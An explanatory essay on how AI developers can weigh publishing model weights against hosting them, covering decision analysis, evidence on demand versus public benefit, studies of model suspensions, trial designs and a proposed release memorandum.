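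Suppose a developer offers a hosted model and is considering publishing its weights. There is a 60% chance that defenders will cope, in which case publication brings a net benefit of 100 units, and a 40% chance that they won't, in which case it brings a net loss of 120. The average result of publishing now is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120, or 12 units, so publishing seems better than keeping the model hosted only.

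The developer could instead wait a year and test how well defenders cope. Waiting would reduce the benefit in the good case from 100 units to 80.

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Publish now | 12 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then publish | 0 |
| Wait, and publish only if a test that is right 75% of the time is favourable | 24 |
| Wait, and publish only if a perfect test is favourable | 48 |

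Waiting is worthwhile in this example if the test is right more than 62.5% of the time. If the developer learns nothing during the delay, people have waited for no benefit.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding whether to adopt AI. A firm facing an irreversible investment and an uncertain return should generally require more than a small expected profit before committing. It can also run a pilot, which lets it learn while keeping its options open. A model developer can do the same by offering a hosted service or by giving selected defenders access for a period.

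The paper also cautions that a sequence of decisions amounts to an option only if the decision-maker can choose differently later. A developer that has already promised to release the weights on a fixed date has given up much of that freedom. A rival can take away most of the rest by publishing an equally dangerous model in the meantime, because the harm may then occur whatever the developer decides.

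Commey's model includes a cost for irreversibility but not this value of learning. The developer in the model chooses an option and the length of any window at the start, and never revises either choice. But Commey recommends that a real developer state in advance what would reopen its decision. The suggested triggers are new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised protections. A developer that had waited could still act on any of these for the current AI model.

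## What evidence separates public benefit from demand for access?

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights has to decide what to measure in the meantime. Figures such as downloads and sign-ups are the easiest to collect, but they measure how many people want the model, not how many it helps or harms.

### How demand and benefit come apart

Someone who switches to an equally good model adds to its user count without gaining anything. People may also want a tool mainly because others have it. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) tested this in experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's education. They had a reason to answer honestly, because their answer helped determine whether they received the subscription or a sum of money. The amount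 they would pay rose by $1.83 for every 10 percentage point increase in the share of teenagers in their state who used AI, and by more than 60% in total as that share rose from 20% to 80%.

Some of the parents also read that students who had used a chatbot for a whole semester later scored nearly 20% lower on a reasoning test without it. Reading this made them more pessimistic about AI but barely changed what they would pay. It also increased support for a ban, with 57% of them preferring a world in which no students used AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. A company could therefore count these parents as customers even though about half of them would rather nobody had the product. No money depended on their answers about a ban, and they could be wrong about the harm. But their willingness to pay is clearly not evidence that they think AI is good for students in general.

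*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in social media. According to Brookings' *Product market traps in social media*, American students who used TikTok would pay an average of $55 for four weeks of access, but would also pay an average of $24 to switch it off for everyone on their campus, including themselves. On the standard measure, TikTok and Instagram made the students better off, but the result became negative once the researchers counted the harm to non-users.

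Cheaper AI can also harm people by filling a market with poor material. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which consumers find a market less useful as the amount of AI-generated content grows. If this effect is strong enough, a fall in the cost of producing AI content lowers total welfare even though prices also fall. The paper proves that this is possible but doesn't show that it is happening. When a developer releases a model's weights, the most obvious third parties affected are the victims of attacks, who don't appear in any figure for users or sales.

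Demand can also understate benefit. A volunteer might download a model once and use it to fix software that runs on millions of phones, whose owners will never hear of the model. Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. A rural clinic might offer $50 for a tool that would save lives, while an investment fund offers $5,000 for one that lets it trade slightly faster than its rivals.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

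The table runs from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it can prove | A real figure | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petitions and open letters | Some people say they want access | More than 200 organisations signed the July 2026 letter on open weights | Signing is cheap, and signers may profit |
| Downloads | A person or a program fetched the file | More than 18 million people use Hugging Face, though this counts users of the platform, not downloads | Automated and unused downloads; copies shared elsewhere |
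| Active use | People find the tool worth their time | About 115 million American adults use generative AI | Includes people who had an equivalent tool |
| Willingness to pay, or to give up access for money | How much users value the tool | $124.50 per user per month on average, for all AI tools together | Depends on income; ignores outsiders |
| Measured outcomes | Something improved | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 | Some of it might have happened anyway |
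| Outcomes compared with the counterfactual, minus harm to others | Public benefit | None yet for a release of weights | Difficult and slow to measure |

A model's download count can be far higher or lower than the number of people who use it. Many companies test their software automatically, and their systems may download a fresh copy of a model for every test, so one team can produce thousands of downloads a month. Other people download a model, find that their computer can't run it, and delete it. But a hosting company might download a model once and then serve it to a million customers. Platforms could make the figure more useful by counting the separate organisations that download a model and excluding known automated systems, although it would still measure only interest in the model.

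Active use shows that people have found something to do with a model, but they may not finish anything valuable. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted three generations of AI coding tools. They matched each developer with a similar one from a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. Developers who adopted all three generations produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. They also made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects, and released 30% more finished software.

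The gain shrank further when the software reached the public. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally grown since mid-2025 in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them. They suggest that final output is limited because people still have to review and release what AI writes. The new apps might also be poor, or users might need more time to find them. The marketplace data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefits could be larger. Even so, measuring only lines of code would have greatly overestimated the effect.

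Economists can put a value on access by asking people what they would accept to give it up. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would go without all AI tools for a month in return for a sum between $1 and $500. From the answers they estimated consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it:

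S = A × N × 12

- S is the consumer surplus per year.
- A is the average amount a user would accept to give up AI for a month, $124.50.
- N is the number of adult users, 115.33 million.

The result is about $172 billion a year, while worldwide consumer revenue from these tools was an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025. Revenue can therefore be far less than what a product is worth even to its own users.

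The average depends on a minority who value AI highly. Half of users would give it up for a month for about $11.50, while 12% refused even $500. The average may be too low because it counts no valuation as more than $500. It may also be too high, because nobody had to give anything up. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* put the surplus at $183 billion a year in July 2026. The growth since March came from new users. The average value per user fell slightly, even though developers had released better models in the meantime.

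Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people about losing every AI tool at once, which is the biggest problem with using their survey for release decisions. Someone who would want $124.50 to give up all the tools might want nothing to give up one, if the others did the same work. The researchers found that people who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, possibly because the tools are close substitutes. They also acknowledge that their estimate leaves out harm and benefit to everyone else. The estimate is good evidence that generative AI is worth a lot to its users, but it can't show whether publishing a particular model's weights adds anything.

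### From 1,000 users to 1,200 fixes

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that helps repair software, and 1,000 security teams adopt it. The public benefit could be much smaller than that user count suggests.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Teams that adopt the model | 1,000 |
| Teams that already had an equivalent | 600 |
| Teams that gain a new ability | 400 |
| Extra fixes they write, at five each | 2,000 |
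| Extra fixes deployed (60%) | 1,200 |

The 600 teams may write thousands of fixes with the new model, but they would have written the same fixes with the old one. The benefit to weigh against any harm is therefore the 1,200 fixes that would not otherwise have reached users.

Comparing fixes with attacks requires a common measure. Suppose that one deployed fix in 20 stops an otherwise successful attack, so the 1,200 fixes prevent 60 attacks. If criminals use the same weights to carry out 45 successful attacks that they could not have managed with another tool, the release prevents 15 more attacks than it causes. If they carry out 80, it causes 20 more than it prevents. A real analysis would also have to account for the damage each attack does.

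The answer depends on how many teams already had an equivalent. If 700 did, the other 300 would deploy 900 extra fixes and prevent 45 attacks, exactly as many as criminals would add. The developer could report 1,000 adopters either way. Asking those teams what they used before would take little effort, and the public would learn more from their answers than from the number of adopters.

### Randomised and staggered access

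The most reliable way to learn what a model adds is to give it to some people at random and compare them with the rest. If more eligible teams apply for subsidised access than a provider can serve, it could draw lots, then count the patches each group installs and the break-ins it suffers. Because chance decides who gets access, the groups should be alike in other ways.

Researchers can't keep published weights from a control group, but they can randomise who receives the resources needed to use them, such as computing time, technical support or a version adapted to the local language. The experiment would measure the benefit of being able to use the model, which is more relevant to a small hospital than being allowed to download it.

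Randomised studies of AI coding tools have had mixed results. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) cites a field experiment at two companies in which developers with GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Demirer and colleagues cite another trial in which more autonomous tools made experienced developers 19% less productive. These results could both be right, because the tools, people and tasks differed, so a single trial can't give a general figure for the benefit of AI.

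The timing of the measurement matters too. The parents' experiments drew on a study of nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students, who used a chatbot for their studies and then took a mathematics test without it. Bursztyn and colleagues report that those with an unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower. Measuring only the students' work with the chatbot would have missed this harm. A version designed to help students solve problems without giving them the solutions had positive effects during use and little or no negative effect afterwards.

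If everyone eligible will eventually get access, organisers can stagger it and compare early recipients with those still waiting. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, is

E = (T₂ − T₁) − (C₂ − C₁)

- E is the estimated effect of access.
- T₁ and T₂ are the results for the group with access, before and after it starts.
- C₁ and C₂ are the results for the waiting group at the same times.

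Suppose hospitals with access to the model go from patching 40% of serious flaws within a month to patching 55%, while hospitals still waiting for it go from 42% to 50%. The first group improved by 15 percentage points and the second by 8, so the estimated effect is 7 points. That estimate is correct only if both groups would have improved by the same amount without the model. Choosing at random which hospitals get access first makes that assumption much safer.

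Security creates two further difficulties. If a hospital with access gets its software supplier to fix a flaw, the waiting hospitals receive the fix too, so the study understates the benefit. Criminals who give up on well-defended hospitals may also attack the waiting ones instead, and the study then overstates the benefit because some of the harm has only moved. Researchers can reduce both problems by assigning whole regions or whole software products to each group. Such grouping doesn't make it possible to measure added attacks, because criminals everywhere can download the weights on the same day.

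### The suspension of Fable 5

Sometimes an outside event makes a model unavailable, which allows a comparison of outcomes with and without it. In June 2026, a US government order took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after its launch, and access returned on July 1. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether losing the model reduced developers' output.

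The study compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 who used the older Claude Opus 4.8 and never used Fable. The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged, meaning accepted, within a week. Hua used a version of the difference-in-differences method to compare the suspension with the periods before and after it when Fable was available.

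Access to Fable 5 raised the share of merged changes by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be anything from slightly negative to moderately positive. Yet the developers clearly wanted the model. They named it in 82.3% of their pull requests while it was first available, but in only 26.9% after it returned.

The suspension is useful for studying substitutes because developers kept their other tools. GitHub (2026) told customers of its Copilot coding assistant that Opus 4.8 and all other Claude models remained available. The study therefore estimates how much Fable 5 added to the next best tools, not the value of AI as a whole. Opus 4.8 scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, but Hua found no sign that the gap affected everyday work. This may be because developers mostly gave the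 models tasks that Opus 4.8 could already do.

The evidence is too weak to show that Fable 5 added nothing:

- **Little room to improve.** These developers already had about 93% of their pull requests merged within a week before Fable's launch. With an interval this wide, the study would probably have missed an improvement of less than about 4 points. To gain 4 points, they would have had to rescue more than half of the changes that weren't being merged.
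- **A limited measure of quality.** In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% of the accepted changes themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge shows that the author was satisfied, but it doesn't show that the code was good.
- **Noise as large as the result.** When Hua compared the suspension with the weeks before Fable's launch, two periods when nobody had the model, the estimated difference was −2.6 points. It was not statistically significant either, but it was larger than the main result.
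- **A narrow group.** The study covers public projects and only a few weeks, and it doesn't measure security work separately. It can't show what the hospitals and software companies that lost access to either model went without.

Hua also examined five other upgrades to newer Claude models, with a larger sample of 1,208 developers. The share of merged changes moved by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). This estimate is more precise and supports the main finding. However, developers chose when to switch, so other differences between the weeks could have affected the result. Together, the comparisons make a large, immediate rise in accepted changes unlikely, but they provide little evidence about whether the newer models produced better code or saved time.

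### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT in early April 2023 over privacy concerns and let it return late that month. Two teams used GitHub records to compare Italian developers with those in neighbouring countries and reached different conclusions.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared the output of more than 36,000 developers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy banned ChatGPT and the first four working days of the ban. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced developers, though they did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers produced more without ChatGPT, and on the first two working days of the ban they were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity. Kreitmeir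 and Raschky suggest that novices may lose time finding and correcting the chatbot's mistakes.

Bonabi and colleagues studied 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal over four months, including eight weeks before the ban and four weeks after it. They estimated that access to ChatGPT raised coding activity by 6.4%, knowledge sharing through reviews and discussions by 9.6%, and the use of new programming languages by 8.4%. In their data, the gain in coding activity went mainly to novices, which is almost the reverse of the other study's result.

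The longer study is better evidence about lasting effects, because software projects take weeks and a developer may work unusually hard in the first days after losing a tool. But over a longer period, something unrelated is more likely to change in Italy and not in France or Portugal. Both teams measured activity on GitHub, and most of the increase in coding with AI doesn't reach finished software, so a 6.4% rise in activity probably means a smaller rise in anything users would notice.

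Italians could also get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that more people were using virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country. GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots were still available. Bonabi and colleagues checked for these responses and judged that they had not materially changed the results. But if many people kept using ChatGPT or an equivalent, both studies would understate what AI was worth to them.

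Both suspensions removed a hosted service, so neither tests the benefit of open weights. The next time a hosted model goes offline, researchers could measure the value of having a copy that nobody can withdraw by comparing organisations that had a self-hosted model ready with similar ones that did not.

### Trials of hosted and self-hosted tools

Hugging Face used a self-hosted model to investigate its July 2026 break-in, but Commey points out that nobody made a matched comparison with other tools. A matched comparison would require trials in which similar teams do the same work with different tools.

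Organisers could take recordings of past intrusions, for which investigators already know what happened, and give each team several of them. For each intrusion, chance would decide which tool the team used:

- a hosted model with its normal safeguards
- the same hosted model with emergency access
- an open-weight model through its developer's hosted service
- the same open-weight model on the team's own machines

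Comparing the two versions of the hosted model would show how much the safeguards slow an investigation. Comparing the two ways of running the open-weight model would show the effect of self-hosting separately from differences in ability. The organisers would record how long each team took to produce an accurate account, which stolen passwords the account missed, how often the model refused, and whether confidential data left the team's systems.

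The emergency access could follow Commey's suggested design, in which the provider would identify responders in advance and authorise them for one case at a time, in an isolated workspace with logs that reveal tampering. If teams with this access worked as fast as teams with their own copy, speed would no longer be a reason to publish the weights. Organisations that can't send their own logs to anyone might still need the weights for confidentiality.

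No such trial has reported results yet. It would have two weaknesses. An exercise lacks the pressure of a real attack, and the organisers would have to lend hardware to small teams that couldn't otherwise run the open model, so those teams' results would show what self-hosting could do for them if somebody paid for the machines.

### Six quantities nobody has measured

Commey lists six quantities that a proper estimate of a release's effects would need and that remain unmeasured:

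1. How long sophisticated adversaries take to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft.
2. How long different defenders take to get a substitute they can legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How often and how quickly access to a model leads to tested protection that is actually in place.
4. How many attackers act only because a public release made it easy, and how much harm they do.
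5. How much extra defensive work results when more people can take part, and how the cost of turning an ability into an attack compares with the cost of turning it into protection.
6. How often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether sensitive evidence can stay inside the defender's own systems.

Some of this evidence requires only better records, such as providers' refusal rates and waiting times. Researchers could also survey defenders about what they would use if a model were unavailable. Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse for software flaws, could publish how long repairs take. The White House announced in July 2026 that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and prioritising flaws, but Commey found no figures in the announcement for repair times or harm avoided.

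The figures for attackers are much harder to get because attackers hide what they do, but there is partial evidence about costs. Commey reports UK AI Security Institute estimates that a long run of a simulated network attack would cost, at advertised prices, about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures cover only the use of the models. An attacker also needs skilled labour and a way into the target, while a defender has to test a repair and install it everywhere. A cheap model could therefore make attacks much cheaper and protection only slightly cheaper, or the reverse, depending on which of these other costs it also reduces.

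Records of how quickly teams patch and what tools they have need to start before a release, because researchers can't easily reconstruct this information afterwards. Commey argues that without such records, nobody can distinguish a real head start for defenders from privileged access that protected no one.

### A release memorandum

Commey recommends that developers write a memorandum for each release decision. They would state the period the decision covers, the groups it affects, and each group's chance of having the capability with and without the release. They would also give the evidence for how access leads to protection or harm, and specify what would make them reconsider the decision. Outsiders could test the memorandum if it also included a prediction for each group and the result that would prove that prediction wrong.

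The table continues the invented example of the 1,000 security teams. The developer compares publishing the weights with continuing to offer only a hosted service, over 12 months.

| Affected group | Substitute without release | Predicted outcome of release | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 security teams without an equivalent | The hosted service, which refuses some of their work | 1,200 extra fixes deployed | Teams with support to run the model deploy no more fixes than teams still waiting for support |
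| Hospitals with confidential records | A weaker open model | The typical investigation of a break-in falls from ten days to six | A matched trial finds the weaker model just as fast |
| Opportunistic attackers | Older open models | At most 45 extra successful attacks | Investigators trace more attacks to the model than this limit implies |
| Well-funded attackers | A comparable foreign model, expected within six months | Little change after six months | No comparable model appears |
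| People who rely on the repaired software | None of their own | Fewer thefts of their data | Thefts fall no faster than among users of similar software without the fixes |

The limit on attacks needs an assumption about what share of them investigators can trace to the model. If they can trace only one attack in five, nine traced attacks would suggest a total of 45, and a tenth traced attack would count against the prediction. The developer should publish that assumption with the limit. Otherwise it could treat a lack of traced attacks as proof of safety, even if nobody was able to trace attacks.

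The developer should also publish the memorandum before the weights, so that it can't choose the most flattering measure later. Someone else should collect the results where possible, because the developer benefits from a good outcome. Predictions about harm should be tested before the weights are released, using simulated attacks and versions of the model with the safeguards removed. Some predictions about benefit can safely be tested after the release, because a disappointing result would mean wasted effort but wouldn't harm anyone.

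Review triggers work best when they include numbers and a planned response. For instance, Commey's trigger, the release of new foreign weights, could become "another developer publishes a model that scores within five points of ours on the agreed cyber test". If that happens before the developer has published its own weights, it might release them sooner. If the teams have deployed fewer than 600 extra fixes six months after publication, the developer could pay for more help with patching and delay the weights of its next model.

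A company that withholds a model should write the same document. It should name the defenders who will not have the model, say what they will use instead, and predict how much harm the delay will prevent. If those defenders suffer break-ins that the model would have helped to stop, or if attackers get an equivalent model within weeks, that would be evidence against withholding, just as extra attacks would be evidence against release.

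Companies have little reason to publish predictions that could embarrass them, so funders and public buyers may have to require them to. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend something similar for AI systems that seek recognition as digital public goods. Each system would come with an annex on its public value and risks, with a small set of mandatory indicators. Decisions about funding, purchasing and renewal would depend on regular outcome reports. A ministry that pays to adapt an open model for its clinics could apply the same rule by renewing the contract only if the clinics' patients are doing better than patients at similar clinics without the model.
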